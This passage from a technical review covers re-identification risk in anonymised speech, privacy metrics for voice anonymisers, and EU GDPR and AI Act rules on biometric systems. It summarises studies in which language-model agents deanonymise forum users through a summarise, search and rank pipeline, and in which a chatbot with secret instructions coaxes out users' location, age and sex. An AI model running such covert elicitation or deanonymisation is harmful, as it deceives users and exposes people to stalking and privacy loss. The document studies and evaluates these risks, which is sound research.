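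In an extreme case, the researchers replaced every word with "lucubratory". The models still did better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.67, apparently because people differ in how long they talk before letting someone else speak. The AUC fell to about 0.57 with a transcript that divided turns differently, so turn length may be much less useful on other recordings.

*Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* tested whether words could identify speakers in anonymised speech from the same collection of calls. Whisper transcribed the anonymised recordings, and a version of LUAR trained on other people's calls compared the transcripts. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for attackers who anonymised their enrolment recordings but hadn't trained on anonymised speech.

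| Attacker | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Sound only, averaged over utterances | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Sound only, pooled moment by moment | 37.1% | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| Words and sound, pooled moment by moment | 37.2% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The 28.2% comes from spontaneous speech, unlike the audiobook result, and controlling for topic gave similar results. The paper concludes that combining words with sound makes a stronger attack, but the table only weakly supports this. Most of the improvement came from the better way of pooling the sound, and adding the words made almost no further difference. The third attacker also had more speakers to learn from, so the comparison isn't exact. A sound-only attacker trained on anonymised speech had an EER of 7.0% with 15 utterances, so this anonymiser still leaked more through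 sound than through words.

Words matter more when the attacker can't use the sound properly. When the enrolment recordings hadn't been anonymised, the words-only attacker had an EER of 26.5% on 15 utterances, against 39.3% for averaged sound. Words would presumably matter most for an anonymiser like T8-1, which removes nearly everything else.

### Age, place and income from text

The attackers described so far compare two samples, but a language model can also infer facts about a person from a single body of text, as an audio language model can from a voice. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct overall, including 78.3% for age, 86.2% for location, 92.7% for birthplace and 62.5% for income level.

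In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 inferred from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn" that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. A transcript of a phone call would preserve a remark like this even if the speaker's voice had been altered or removed.

GPT-4's 86.2% measures how often it agreed with careful human readers about people whose comments gave their location away, not the chance of locating a random Reddit user. The researchers created the correct answers by reading the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and kept only the answers they were fairly sure of. Fewer than half the profiles had a location label. The researchers estimate that the model needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did.

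A conversational system can also ask questions to draw out personal information that a speaker hasn't volunteered. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. The simulated users had instructions to keep these private, but the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. This approach would still work in a cascade that sends only transcripts to its language model.

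### Recognising an author

Authorship recognition, which matches a text to samples of known people's writing, used to require a model trained for the task. General language models can now do some of it without that training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method in which Llama 3 picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs. It also describes a tournament method that picked the right author out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, but the texts were computer programs, so the result is weak evidence about speech.

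*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses the probabilities a language model assigns to words to measure how well one text's style carries over to another. The method needs no examples labelled by author, and its results improved consistently with larger models. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents an agent that searches for possible authors, collects samples of their writing, and compares these with the target text using both a language model's analysis and measurements of vocabulary, syntax and readability.

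### Finding one person among thousands

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests complete attacks, which start with an anonymous profile and end with a name or a matching account. It reports precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of findable people the system correctly identifies. A system can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

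In one experiment, researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications it made were correct, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

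For larger tests, the researchers divided the work into steps. A language model summarises what each account reveals, a vector search finds the closest candidates, and a stronger model compares the shortlist. The system then ranks the proposed matches by confidence so the attacker can discard doubtful ones. The table compares this system with an older statistical method, adapted from an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released.

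| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a user's posts in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

The LinkedIn figure may be slightly too high, because the paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% at the same precision with about the same number of candidates. At 90% precision, recall in that analysis falls only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, so a larger pool adds little protection.

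The amount and type of text make a much bigger difference. In the film test, where the system had only people's opinions of films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users whose two sets of posts shared one film and 48.1% for those whose posts shared at least ten. The clinic's 4,000 patients would be a smaller pool than any in the table, but a ten-second message contains far less text than these users had written. A year of conversations with a voice assistant would be a closer comparison.

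The table also assumes that the person is always among the candidates. An attacker often can't know this, and every search for someone who isn't there is a chance to accuse a stranger. Lermen and colleagues write precision as

πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of searches in which the person is among the candidates, and R is recall. M is the share of those searches that end in a wrong match, and F is the share of the remaining searches in which the system names someone anyway. They report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if π is only one in 10,000.

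That claim goes beyond the data. It requires F to be below about one in a million, but the experiment included only about 5,000 people who had no match. Even if the system named nobody in those cases, the true F could plausibly be 0.06%, and precision would then be under 2%. The experiment supports the claim that false matches are uncommon, but it can't establish the precision when true matches are that rare.

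Recall may also be overstated, because people who publicly link their accounts probably take less care than those who want to stay anonymous. One test did use people whose names had been withheld, and its material was the closest of all these experiments to a transcript of someone talking. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who discussed their past research. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully confirm them.

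### Rewriting the words

The simplest defence is to delete names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, and GPT-4 still gave the right location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best on comments that stated the answer and had little effect on those that only hinted at it. *Author attribution as a privacy adversary*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, found that masking names gave transcribed speech no meaningful protection against authorship models. Paraphrasing with a language model reduced the authorship models' performance on conversational data by more than half.

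*Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adds paraphrasing to an anonymiser that transcribes and resynthesises phone calls. A language model rewrites the transcript and replaces identifying details with invented ones, then a synthesiser reads it in a new voice. Rewriting about 16 utterances at once worked better than rewriting them one by one, because it also changed where the speaker's turns began and ended. An authorship model became better at recognising speakers as it received more utterances without rewriting, but it stayed close to chance when the utterances were rewritten.

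The rewritten speech sounded natural, but it lost some of the meaning. Identical transcripts score 1 on the two similarity measures the researchers used, and models too small to follow the instructions had scored about 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.70 and 0.74, and Gemma 3, a small open model, scored 0.65 and 0.58. A clinic could run Gemma on its own computers, but to use GPT-5 it would have to send another company the words it was trying to protect. GPT-5 also cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6. The instructions asked for shorter text, but shortening can remove hesitations, sarcasm and revealing phrases that someone listening for signs of confusion or distress might need.

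The attacker in this test was also weak, because it hadn't been trained on rewritten text. Voice anonymisers looked much stronger before attackers were trained on their output, and Aggazzotti and colleagues expect that the same could happen with text rewriting.

Their test controlled for topic, so it mainly measured whether the attacker could recognise a way of speaking. The large-scale attacks by Lermen and colleagues rely on what people say about themselves, which a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve. Lermen and colleagues also don't expect AI providers to block such attacks reliably, because summarising a profile or ranking a list looks like ordinary work.

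The ferry and the orchestra reveal more about the patient on Arran than her phrasing does. If the rewriter keeps those details, her neighbours can still recognise her. It could invent a different reason for missing Thursday without much harm, but if it also changes her phone number, the clinic can't ring her back.

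## Measuring the risk to an individual speaker

A patient who phones a clinic needs to know how likely someone is to identify her in particular. Most tests of anonymisers report the equal error rate (EER), which doesn't measure this because it averages over many people and assumes a threshold that an attacker has no reason to use. Newer measures estimate the chance of picking one person out of a group, or how much a recording reveals about who is speaking. By these measures, the risk differs greatly between people, and changing the anonymiser or the attacker often changes who is most exposed.

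### What the equal error rate hides

Suppose an anonymiser fails completely for one speaker in ten and works perfectly for everyone else. At a threshold where the attacker falsely matches a share x of different-speaker pairs, the attacker also matches a share x of the well-protected speakers' same-speaker pairs by chance, and so misses 0.9(1 − x) of all same-speaker pairs. The two error rates are equal when 0.9(1 − x) = x, which gives an equal error rate (EER) of about 47%. That would suggest excellent protection even though a tenth of the speakers had none.

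Real results can also vary widely between speakers. In the attack that used only the words of audiobook readers, the mean EER was 35%, but one reader's was 1.6%.

The EER also doesn't measure how many of an attacker's matches are right. The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge used 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*). The table applies two EERs to those pairs. The first is roughly what the best challenge attackers achieved against the strongest anonymisers, and the second is the 2024 figure for unprotected speech.

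| EER | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 748 | 5,163 | 13% |
| 4.6% | 951 | 950 | 50% |

The second row is approximate because 4.6% is the average of separate rates for women and men. Both shares depend on the mix of pairs, which here has about 21 different-speaker pairs for every same-speaker pair. With equal numbers of each, 75% of the matches at an EER of 25% would be correct.

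*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) points out that some attackers would choose a threshold that gives more false alarms to avoid missing the right person. A stalker with time to check a long list by hand might do this.

Other attackers would want only a few reliable matches. If the scores for both kinds of pairs followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker with an EER of 25% could raise the threshold until only one different-speaker pair in 1,000 passed. On the challenge's pairs, that would give about 41 true matches and 21 false ones, so two-thirds of the matches would be right, but the attacker would miss 96% of the same-speaker pairs.

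*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing anonymisers at such low false-match rates because even a few successful identifications are a serious breach. In its experiments, attackers with similar EERs could differ in effectiveness by orders of magnitude at these rates. Simple attacks also recovered speakers' gender and accent almost perfectly after anonymisation, a leak that the EER doesn't measure.

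### Linkability and singling out

In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities set out three tests for whether data is anonymous. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link records of the same person, or infer more about someone by combining the data with other information. Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, turned the first two tests into measurements for speech. The French data protection authority, CNIL, formally validated the framework. This validation doesn't certify any anonymiser, and the acceptable level of risk still depends on the use.

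Linkability is the probability that an attacker who compares an anonymised voice with the voices of N known people finds the right person's voice most similar. If x is the embedding of the anonymised voice and e₁ to e_N are the embeddings of the known voices, an attack on speaker i succeeds when s(x, e_i) is greater than s(x, e_j) for every other person j, where s is the cosine similarity. Random guessing would succeed with probability 1/N.

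Singling out is the probability that a rule matches exactly one person in the dataset. The attacker builds the rule from a known person's voice and sets its threshold so that the rule should match one person on average. Vauquier and colleagues count the attack as successful even if the rule matches someone else, since isolating a person's record can expose them before anyone knows their name.

This definition makes the chance level high. If each of N people independently has a 1/N chance of matching, the probability of exactly one match is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which approaches 37% as N grows. A singling-out score of 40% is therefore close to what random matching would achieve.

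Vauquier and colleagues tested the 2024 baseline B1 on recordings from Common Voice, with up to 22,024 speakers. The table shows linkability when the attacker had one utterance to identify and had trained on B1's output. The challenge calls this attacker semi-informed, but Vauquier and colleagues call it informed.

| Speech | 20 known people | 10,000 known people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 0.01% |
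| Unprotected | 82% | 35% |
| Anonymised with B1 | 77% | 21% |

Even among 10,000 people, the attacker linked about one anonymised utterance in five to the right speaker. With up to 30 utterances per speaker, linkability reached 96% and singling out reached 99%. The anonymiser tested, B1, was already one of the weaker ones, so these figures don't describe the best systems.

Vauquier and colleagues criticise the EER for staying between roughly 10% and 20% while linkability varied so much. Part of this contrast comes from how the two measures are defined. The EER is a rate per pair of recordings, so adding more people to the search shouldn't change it much. But the chance of finding one person among thousands depends on the size of the group, which linkability takes into account directly.

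A singling-out score near chance, about 37%, doesn't establish that a voice is safe. For single utterances of unprotected speech, the score fell from 57% to 38% as the group grew, yet an attacker could still link 35% of such utterances among 10,000 people.

The framework leaves out the third legal test, inference. Vauquier and colleagues argue that software can extract few attributes from speech, with limited accuracy, and that an attacker would need a table of those attributes for everyone in the search. This is a reason to doubt that attributes would identify a speaker, but a weaker reason to ignore what they reveal about someone whose record the attacker has already isolated, especially given the near-perfect results for gender and accent in *VoxGuard*.

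Later work has adopted both measures, sometimes with a weaker attacker. *VoxTubeS* (2026), which analyses collections of anonymised synthetic speech, compares original enrolment recordings with anonymised ones, using recognisers trained on ordinary speech. This is the ignorant attacker, against which the anonymiser K2 looked perfect in 2020, and using a better measure does not correct for the attacker's weakness.

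#### When the attacker also knows a location

Recordings often come with other data, such as a postcode. In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a location helps an attacker single someone out. No public dataset pairs voices with addresses, so they gave Common Voice speakers invented locations that matched the population of Rutland, a small English county. The table shows results for B1 with 12,800 candidates and one utterance each.

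| What the attacker has | Average number of candidates left | Chance level | Singling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 12,800 | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Voice and smallest census area | 123 | 37.0% | 58.5% |
| Voice, census area and the fact that the person lives alone | 24 | 37.8% | 71.8% |

The voice alone seemed almost useless for identifying a speaker, but it helped once the location had narrowed the search. The probability of a correct random guess rose by only one percentage point, so the smaller group does not explain the gain. Knowing the locations of 10% of the speakers also increased the risk of identification.

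Real locations, unlike the invented ones, would be connected with accent, so they could help an attacker even more if anonymisation left the accent intact. If the clinic sent an outside company its anonymised messages with the callers' postcodes attached, tests on the sound alone would underestimate the risk.

### Disclosure in bits

Some researchers measure, in bits, how much a recording reveals about who is speaking. Picking one person out of 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, and picking one out of 4,000 takes about 12. If a recording raises an attacker's chance of picking the right person out of N people from 1/N to p, it reveals log₂(Np) bits. Each bit doubles that chance, so among 40 people, one bit raises it from 2.5% to 5%, and two bits raise it to 10%.

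*The Privacy ZEBRA* (2020) was an early measure of this kind. It gives the average disclosure without assuming how likely the attacker considered a match beforehand.

#### Similarity rank disclosure

In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, the researchers rank everyone in a database by similarity to each test recording and note the true speaker's position. Over many recordings, this gives p_k, the probability that the true speaker is in position k. The disclosure for that position is log₂(Np_k), where N is the number of people in the database. This measure includes information that an attacker could use even when the true speaker isn't ranked first. For example, if the true speaker is usually in the top five, the attacker can ignore most of the other people.

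Chandra and colleagues applied the measure to seven anonymisers from the 2024 challenge, with 40 speakers and with recognisers trained on each anonymiser's output. The table shows results for five of the seven.

| Anonymiser | EER | Right person ranked first | Average disclosure | Largest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 0.52 bits | 2.35 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 0.14 bits | 1.60 bits |
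| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.05 bits | 0.96 bits |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |

T8-5 and T10-2 have almost the same EER, but the recogniser ranked the right person first 15 times as often with T10-2. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2 resynthesised the enrolment recordings in the speakers' original voices, leaving them effectively unprotected. In the official test, this would have made the enrolment recordings harder to match with the anonymised trial recordings. Chandra and colleagues pooled the two sets, which avoided the mismatch. Much of the difference may come from this pooling, so the result is stronger evidence against T10-2's 2024 score than for the new measure.

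The largest disclosure in the table is for the most revealing position in the ranking across all 40 speakers, not for the most exposed person. The original study estimated disclosure for each person, using unprotected speech. Pitch disclosed about one bit on average, out of the 13.5 needed to pick one speaker from 11,696, yet a few people seemed almost perfectly identifiable from pitch alone. Those extreme estimates come from curves fitted to sparse data for each speaker, so they are less certain than the average.

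#### Local information disclosure

*Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns, Drossos and colleagues, 2026) measures the disclosure from each utterance separately. The researchers convert the attacker's similarity scores into a probability for every known person, then calculate how much privacy the speaker has lost, in bits. Unlike a ranking, these probabilities show whether the best match is ahead by a narrow or a wide margin.

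Among the leading systems tested from the 2024 challenge, even those with an EER of 48%, close to the ideal 50%, revealed one bit of information about the speaker's identity in the worst case for a single utterance. This made the attacker twice as likely to identify the speaker as a random guess would be. Among the clinic's 4,000 patients, the chance of naming the right one would rise from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is still very low.

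Small disclosures can accumulate, because bits from independent sources add up. Twelve independent utterances that each disclosed one bit would be enough to pick one patient out of 4,000. But a real caller's utterances aren't independent, and few would disclose as much as the worst case. In the earlier study's tests of pitch, disclosure grew far more slowly with recording length than the theoretical limits allow, and eventually levelled off.

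These measures can rank anonymisers differently. *Beyond EER* (2026) compared systems on more than 3.4 million trials and found that none did best on every aspect of privacy and intelligibility.

### Whether the same people are always at risk

If some voices were always easy to recognise, the clinic could find those patients and take extra care with their messages. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) looked for such people among 4,949 Common Voice speakers. They tested two anonymisers, B3 and B5, against three attackers, giving each attacker one, three or five utterances, for a total of 18 combinations. The attackers were the 2024 challenge's ECAPA-TDNN recogniser, a version of it that uses WavLM features, and a deep ResNet. They trained each attacker on the output of the anonymiser it was attacking.

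For every combination, the researchers tried to link each speaker 55 times, among groups of 21 to 22,024 people. The scores clustered at the extremes, so an average would describe few of the people tested. Most speakers were almost never linked when the attackers had one utterance, and most were linked every time when the attackers had five.

For each combination, the researchers then listed the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link and the quarter who were hardest. Only five speakers were among the easiest in all 18 combinations, and 166 were among the hardest in all 18. But 87% of the speakers were among the easiest at least once, and 92% were among the hardest at least once.

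The lists still overlapped. When only the attacker changed, their Jaccard similarity (the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one) averaged 0.39 for the easiest speakers and 0.47 for the hardest. When only the anonymiser changed, it averaged about 0.29 and 0.34, and changing the number of utterances had a similar effect.

Two random lists, each containing a quarter of the speakers, would have a similarity of about 0.14. The voice itself therefore seems to make some difference, although tied scores could have lengthened some lists and raised the overlap. Dufour and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the combination of speaker, anonymiser, attacker and amount of speech.

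"Easy" and "hard" are also relative here. A strong attacker with five utterances could still link a speaker in the hardest quarter fairly often, so nobody can treat the 166 as a list of safe voices. The clinic also couldn't identify its vulnerable patients once and rely on the result after changing anonymisers.

The same limit applies to any score for a whole system. Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, argue that a score describes one combination of anonymiser, dataset and attacker, not a fixed property of the anonymiser. They want researchers to state all three and publish the raw similarity scores, so that others can apply new measures to old systems without repeating the attack.

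### Differences between groups

The 2024 challenge's recogniser had an EER of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men on unprotected speech. The test enrolled only 16 women and 13 men, so this gap is weak evidence that men are much easier to recognise. The rates correspond to about 48 missed matches out of 548 same-speaker pairs for women and two out of 449 for men. Each enrolled woman accounts for an average of about 34 pairs, so a few women whose recordings varied a lot could explain most of the gap.

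After anonymisation, whether women or men had the higher EER depended on the system. With T17, the EER was 34% for women and 20% for men, while with T33-2 it was 24% for women and 37% for men. Several other systems had gaps of less than half a percentage point.

Tomashenko and colleagues also divide each gap by the average of the two EERs. By this measure, the inequality is greatest on unprotected speech, at 182%. But the measure tends to fall as anonymisation improves, because the average EER rises. The same 8.4-point gap would be only 21% if the average were 40%.

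#### VoxAnon

Uneven data can create or hide differences between groups. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) therefore built a dataset from VoxCeleb recordings, with similar numbers of speakers in each gender, age band, accent and pitch group. Recordings of 1,000 people are used to train attackers. The test set has 50 speakers to identify and 100 enrolled speakers, giving 500 same-speaker pairs and 49,500 different-speaker pairs. Each person's test and enrolment recordings come from different videos, chosen for their dissimilar content, so an attacker can't rely on a shared topic or room.

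The researchers tested B3, B4 and B5 against four attackers, including the official one from the 2026 challenge. The table shows each group's average EER across the four attackers. A lower EER means speakers in that group were easier to recognise.

| Group | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accent | 25.1% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| Indian accent | 28.6% | 19.4% | 28.3% |
| Australian accent | 27.2% | 23.0% | 32.1% |
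| Accent from England | 32.1% | 25.9% | 31.7% |
| High-pitched voice | 27.2% | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| Low-pitched voice | 30.1% | 24.1% | 31.1% |
| Women | 28.5% | 21.3% | 30.3% |
| Men | 29.4% | 21.2% | 30.3% |

Speakers with US accents were the easiest accent group to recognise in 10 of the 12 combinations of attacker and anonymiser. High-pitched speakers were the easiest of three pitch groups in 11 of the 12, although the gaps between groups were usually smaller. The results for pitch are therefore at least as consistent as those for accent, which the researchers call the trait with the most consistent ordering.

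Gender made little difference on average. On unprotected speech, women had higher EERs than men against three of the four attackers, but the gap was never more than 2.3 points. The challenge's gap of 8.4 points may therefore be due more to the particular few speakers it included than to a general difference between women's and men's voices.

The accent results also come from only 12 or 13 test speakers per group, and the same people appeared in all 12 combinations, so a few unusual voices could have produced a consistent pattern.

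An attacker's training data can change which group appears most exposed. When the attackers trained on a random, mostly male sample of VoxCeleb speakers, men were easier to recognise than women in 75% of the test set-ups. When they trained on balanced data, neither sex was clearly easier to recognise. But balancing the data slightly increased the share of set-ups in which people over 60 were the hardest age group to recognise.

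#### Groups and languages not yet tested

VoxAnon covers adults with four English accents. It has no category for children, for people whose speech is affected by illness or disability, or for most people who speak English as a second language. It also puts everyone over 60 in one group. The 2024 challenge compared only women and men, all reading English audiobooks.

The 2026 challenge's baseline results for French, Spanish and German are averages for each language, so they don't show whether some speakers are easier to identify than others. These studies provide no figures for most other languages. A clinic's callers include many of the people missing from these tests, such as children, patients recovering from strokes and people who speak little English. An unusual voice might be easier to pick out, or it might be harder if the recogniser was trained on few similar voices.

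## Intended purpose and capability in the law

A dictation tool built on Whisper computes vectors that an engineer could use to recognise a patient, even if its provider sells it only to produce text. Most European rules depend on why someone processes a voice or what a provider says a system is for, so this capability doesn't change the tool's legal status under them. The exceptions are one definition of biometric data, the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a ban that took effect in December 2026. In the United States, some court rulings also depend on what a company could do with the data it holds.

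### What counts as biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data in Article 4(14) as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. This is a test of capability, which a speaker embedding clearly meets.

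Whisper's internal vectors are a harder case. They result from technical processing, and Srivastava and colleagues could often identify speakers from a comparable encoder's output. A provider could argue that its vectors allow identification only after someone trains a classifier and obtains other recordings of the same people. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities, took the broad view that voice data is inherently biometric.

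Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. A clinic that compares an anonymous message with recordings of its 4,000 patients has this purpose, whereas a dictation provider that computes vectors to produce text does not.

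Article 9 covers data about health and ethnic origin whether or not anyone wants to identify the speaker. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the Act's bans, cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case about Meta. The court held that processing falls under Article 9 if it allows sensitive information to be revealed. Taken literally, this could cover nearly all recorded speech, since a voice can reveal illness. However, the case concerned the websites and apps that people visited, and applying the ruling that broadly to speech would be a large step.

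The AI Act's definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), begins like the GDPR's but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A pitch measurement that couldn't single anyone out can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The omission is deliberate, because the Act also covers systems that sort people into groups or infer their emotions.

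| Provision | What it decides | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 4(14) | Whether data are biometric | Whether they allow or confirm identification |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Whether the ban on processing biometric data applies | Whether someone processes them in order to identify a person |
| AI Act, Article 3(34) | Whether data are biometric | Whether they result from technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics |
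| AI Act, Annex III, point 1 | Whether a biometric system is high-risk | What the provider intends the system to do |

The AI Act's broad definition has little effect on its own. A system can process biometric data without being high-risk, as long as its purpose isn't listed in Annex III.

### How the AI Act classifies biometric systems

The Act permits high-risk systems but requires their providers to assess and reduce the risks, show that the systems perform accurately, and allow for human oversight. Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition.

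The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed guide to these categories. It isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The May draft is still the version on the Commission's page, so the examples below may change.

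#### Remote identification

Under the AI Act, a system counts as remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement, and it compares their biometric data with a reference database. Recital 15 (AI Act Explorer) lists voice and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) among the features such a system might use. The European Commission's web page *Biometrics* gives examples from the draft, including software that matches recordings against a database of known voiceprints.

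Verification is outside the category. If a caller says she is Mrs Murray and the clinic's system only checks that claim, the system isn't high-risk on this ground. If she leaves no name and the system compares her voice with those of all 4,000 patients, it probably is. Her speaking into a phone probably doesn't change this, because under the draft people must consciously take part in being identified, and telling them about it isn't enough. Both systems could use the same speaker recogniser with the same error rates.

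#### Categorisation

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups on the basis of their biometric data. It is high-risk only if the system infers a trait that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. The European Commission therefore does not classify systems that estimate age or gender as high-risk. It does classify as high-risk a system that infers early signs of disease from the way patients walk, and another that sorts airport passengers by ethnic origin. A system that detected Parkinson's disease from voice would presumably be high-risk too, since the Commission's draft lists voice alongside gait as a behavioural biometric.

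It is unclear how the law treats accent. One of the draft's examples is a tool that analyses an asylum seeker's dialect to establish where the person comes from. The draft explains that this isn't identification and refers readers to the rules on categorisation and migration, but it doesn't decide whether a dialect reveals ethnic origin. Inferring ancestry from accent is unreliable, but it is still inference, and it may do more harm than an accurate inference would.

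#### Emotion recognition

A call centre that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to find out whether they are angry uses a high-risk system, even if it never identifies them. The clinic plans to have an outside company flag distressed callers, and that system would also be high-risk. A system that only detected a tired voice would not be, because pain and fatigue don't count as emotions.

The source of the inference also matters. Under the draft, software that infers emotions from typed text doesn't use biometric data. If the same holds for transcripts, a cascade that judged a caller's distress from her words would fall outside the category, but an end-to-end model that judged it from her voice would not. The draft's example of text analysis includes stylometry, the measurement of writing style, so software that recognises people by how they write may fall outside the biometric rules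 altogether. It can still identify a speaker, and the GDPR applies to it.

### The exemptions and the exception for profiling

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
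- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can penalise it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. A language model and a separate speaker recogniser that feeds it labels would count as one system.

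The exemption in Article 6(3) is not available for a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their health, economic situation or behaviour. A tool that infers illness from a voice does this, so its provider can rarely use the exemption, even when a doctor makes the final decision.

Sorting people by age or sex is profiling only if the operator draws conclusions about them from the result. Estimating age from a voice isn't high-risk under the biometric rules, but a system that used the estimate to price life insurance would be high-risk under a different entry in Annex III.

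### The ban on inferring certain traits

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that claims to infer a person's race from their voice. The ban doesn't cover analysing a whole group without singling anyone out, or labelling lawfully acquired datasets, which researchers may need to do to test for bias.

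Age, health and ethnic origin are not on this list. The GDPR treats "racial or ethnic origin" as one category, but the AI Act bans inferring race and classes inferring ethnic origin as high-risk. *HearSay*, the benchmark of what models infer from voices, has "South Asian" and "East Asian" among its accent labels. A product that gave callers such labels could be describing their pronunciation, ethnic origin or race, which would make it unregulated, high-risk or illegal, respectively.

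Under Article 50(3), a business or public body that uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, with some exceptions for law enforcement. This duty also covers traits such as age, because the Act's definition of categorisation isn't limited to sensitive traits.

| Rule | Age | Health | Ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
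| AI Act, Annex III, point 1(b) (high-risk) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) (ban) | No | No | No, but it covers race |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) (duty to inform) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three AI Act rules apply only to inferences from biometric data. Article 9 of the GDPR also covers health or ethnic origin inferred from a speaker's words.

### When a capability becomes part of the purpose

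A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. For Annex III, the draft calls this "the only relevant determinant". Misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

This gives providers a reason to describe their products vaguely. The European Commission tries to prevent that with a draft rule for systems with many uses. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

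Capability is therefore evidence of purpose, but it can't make a system high-risk by itself. A provider that rules out speaker identification clearly and everywhere keeps its system out of the category, however well the model recognises voices. The rule could also cover too many systems. Annex III lists uses in eight broad areas, including education, employment and justice, and a general assistant could be used in most of them. A strict reading would make any assistant high-risk if its provider failed to rule out every listed use.

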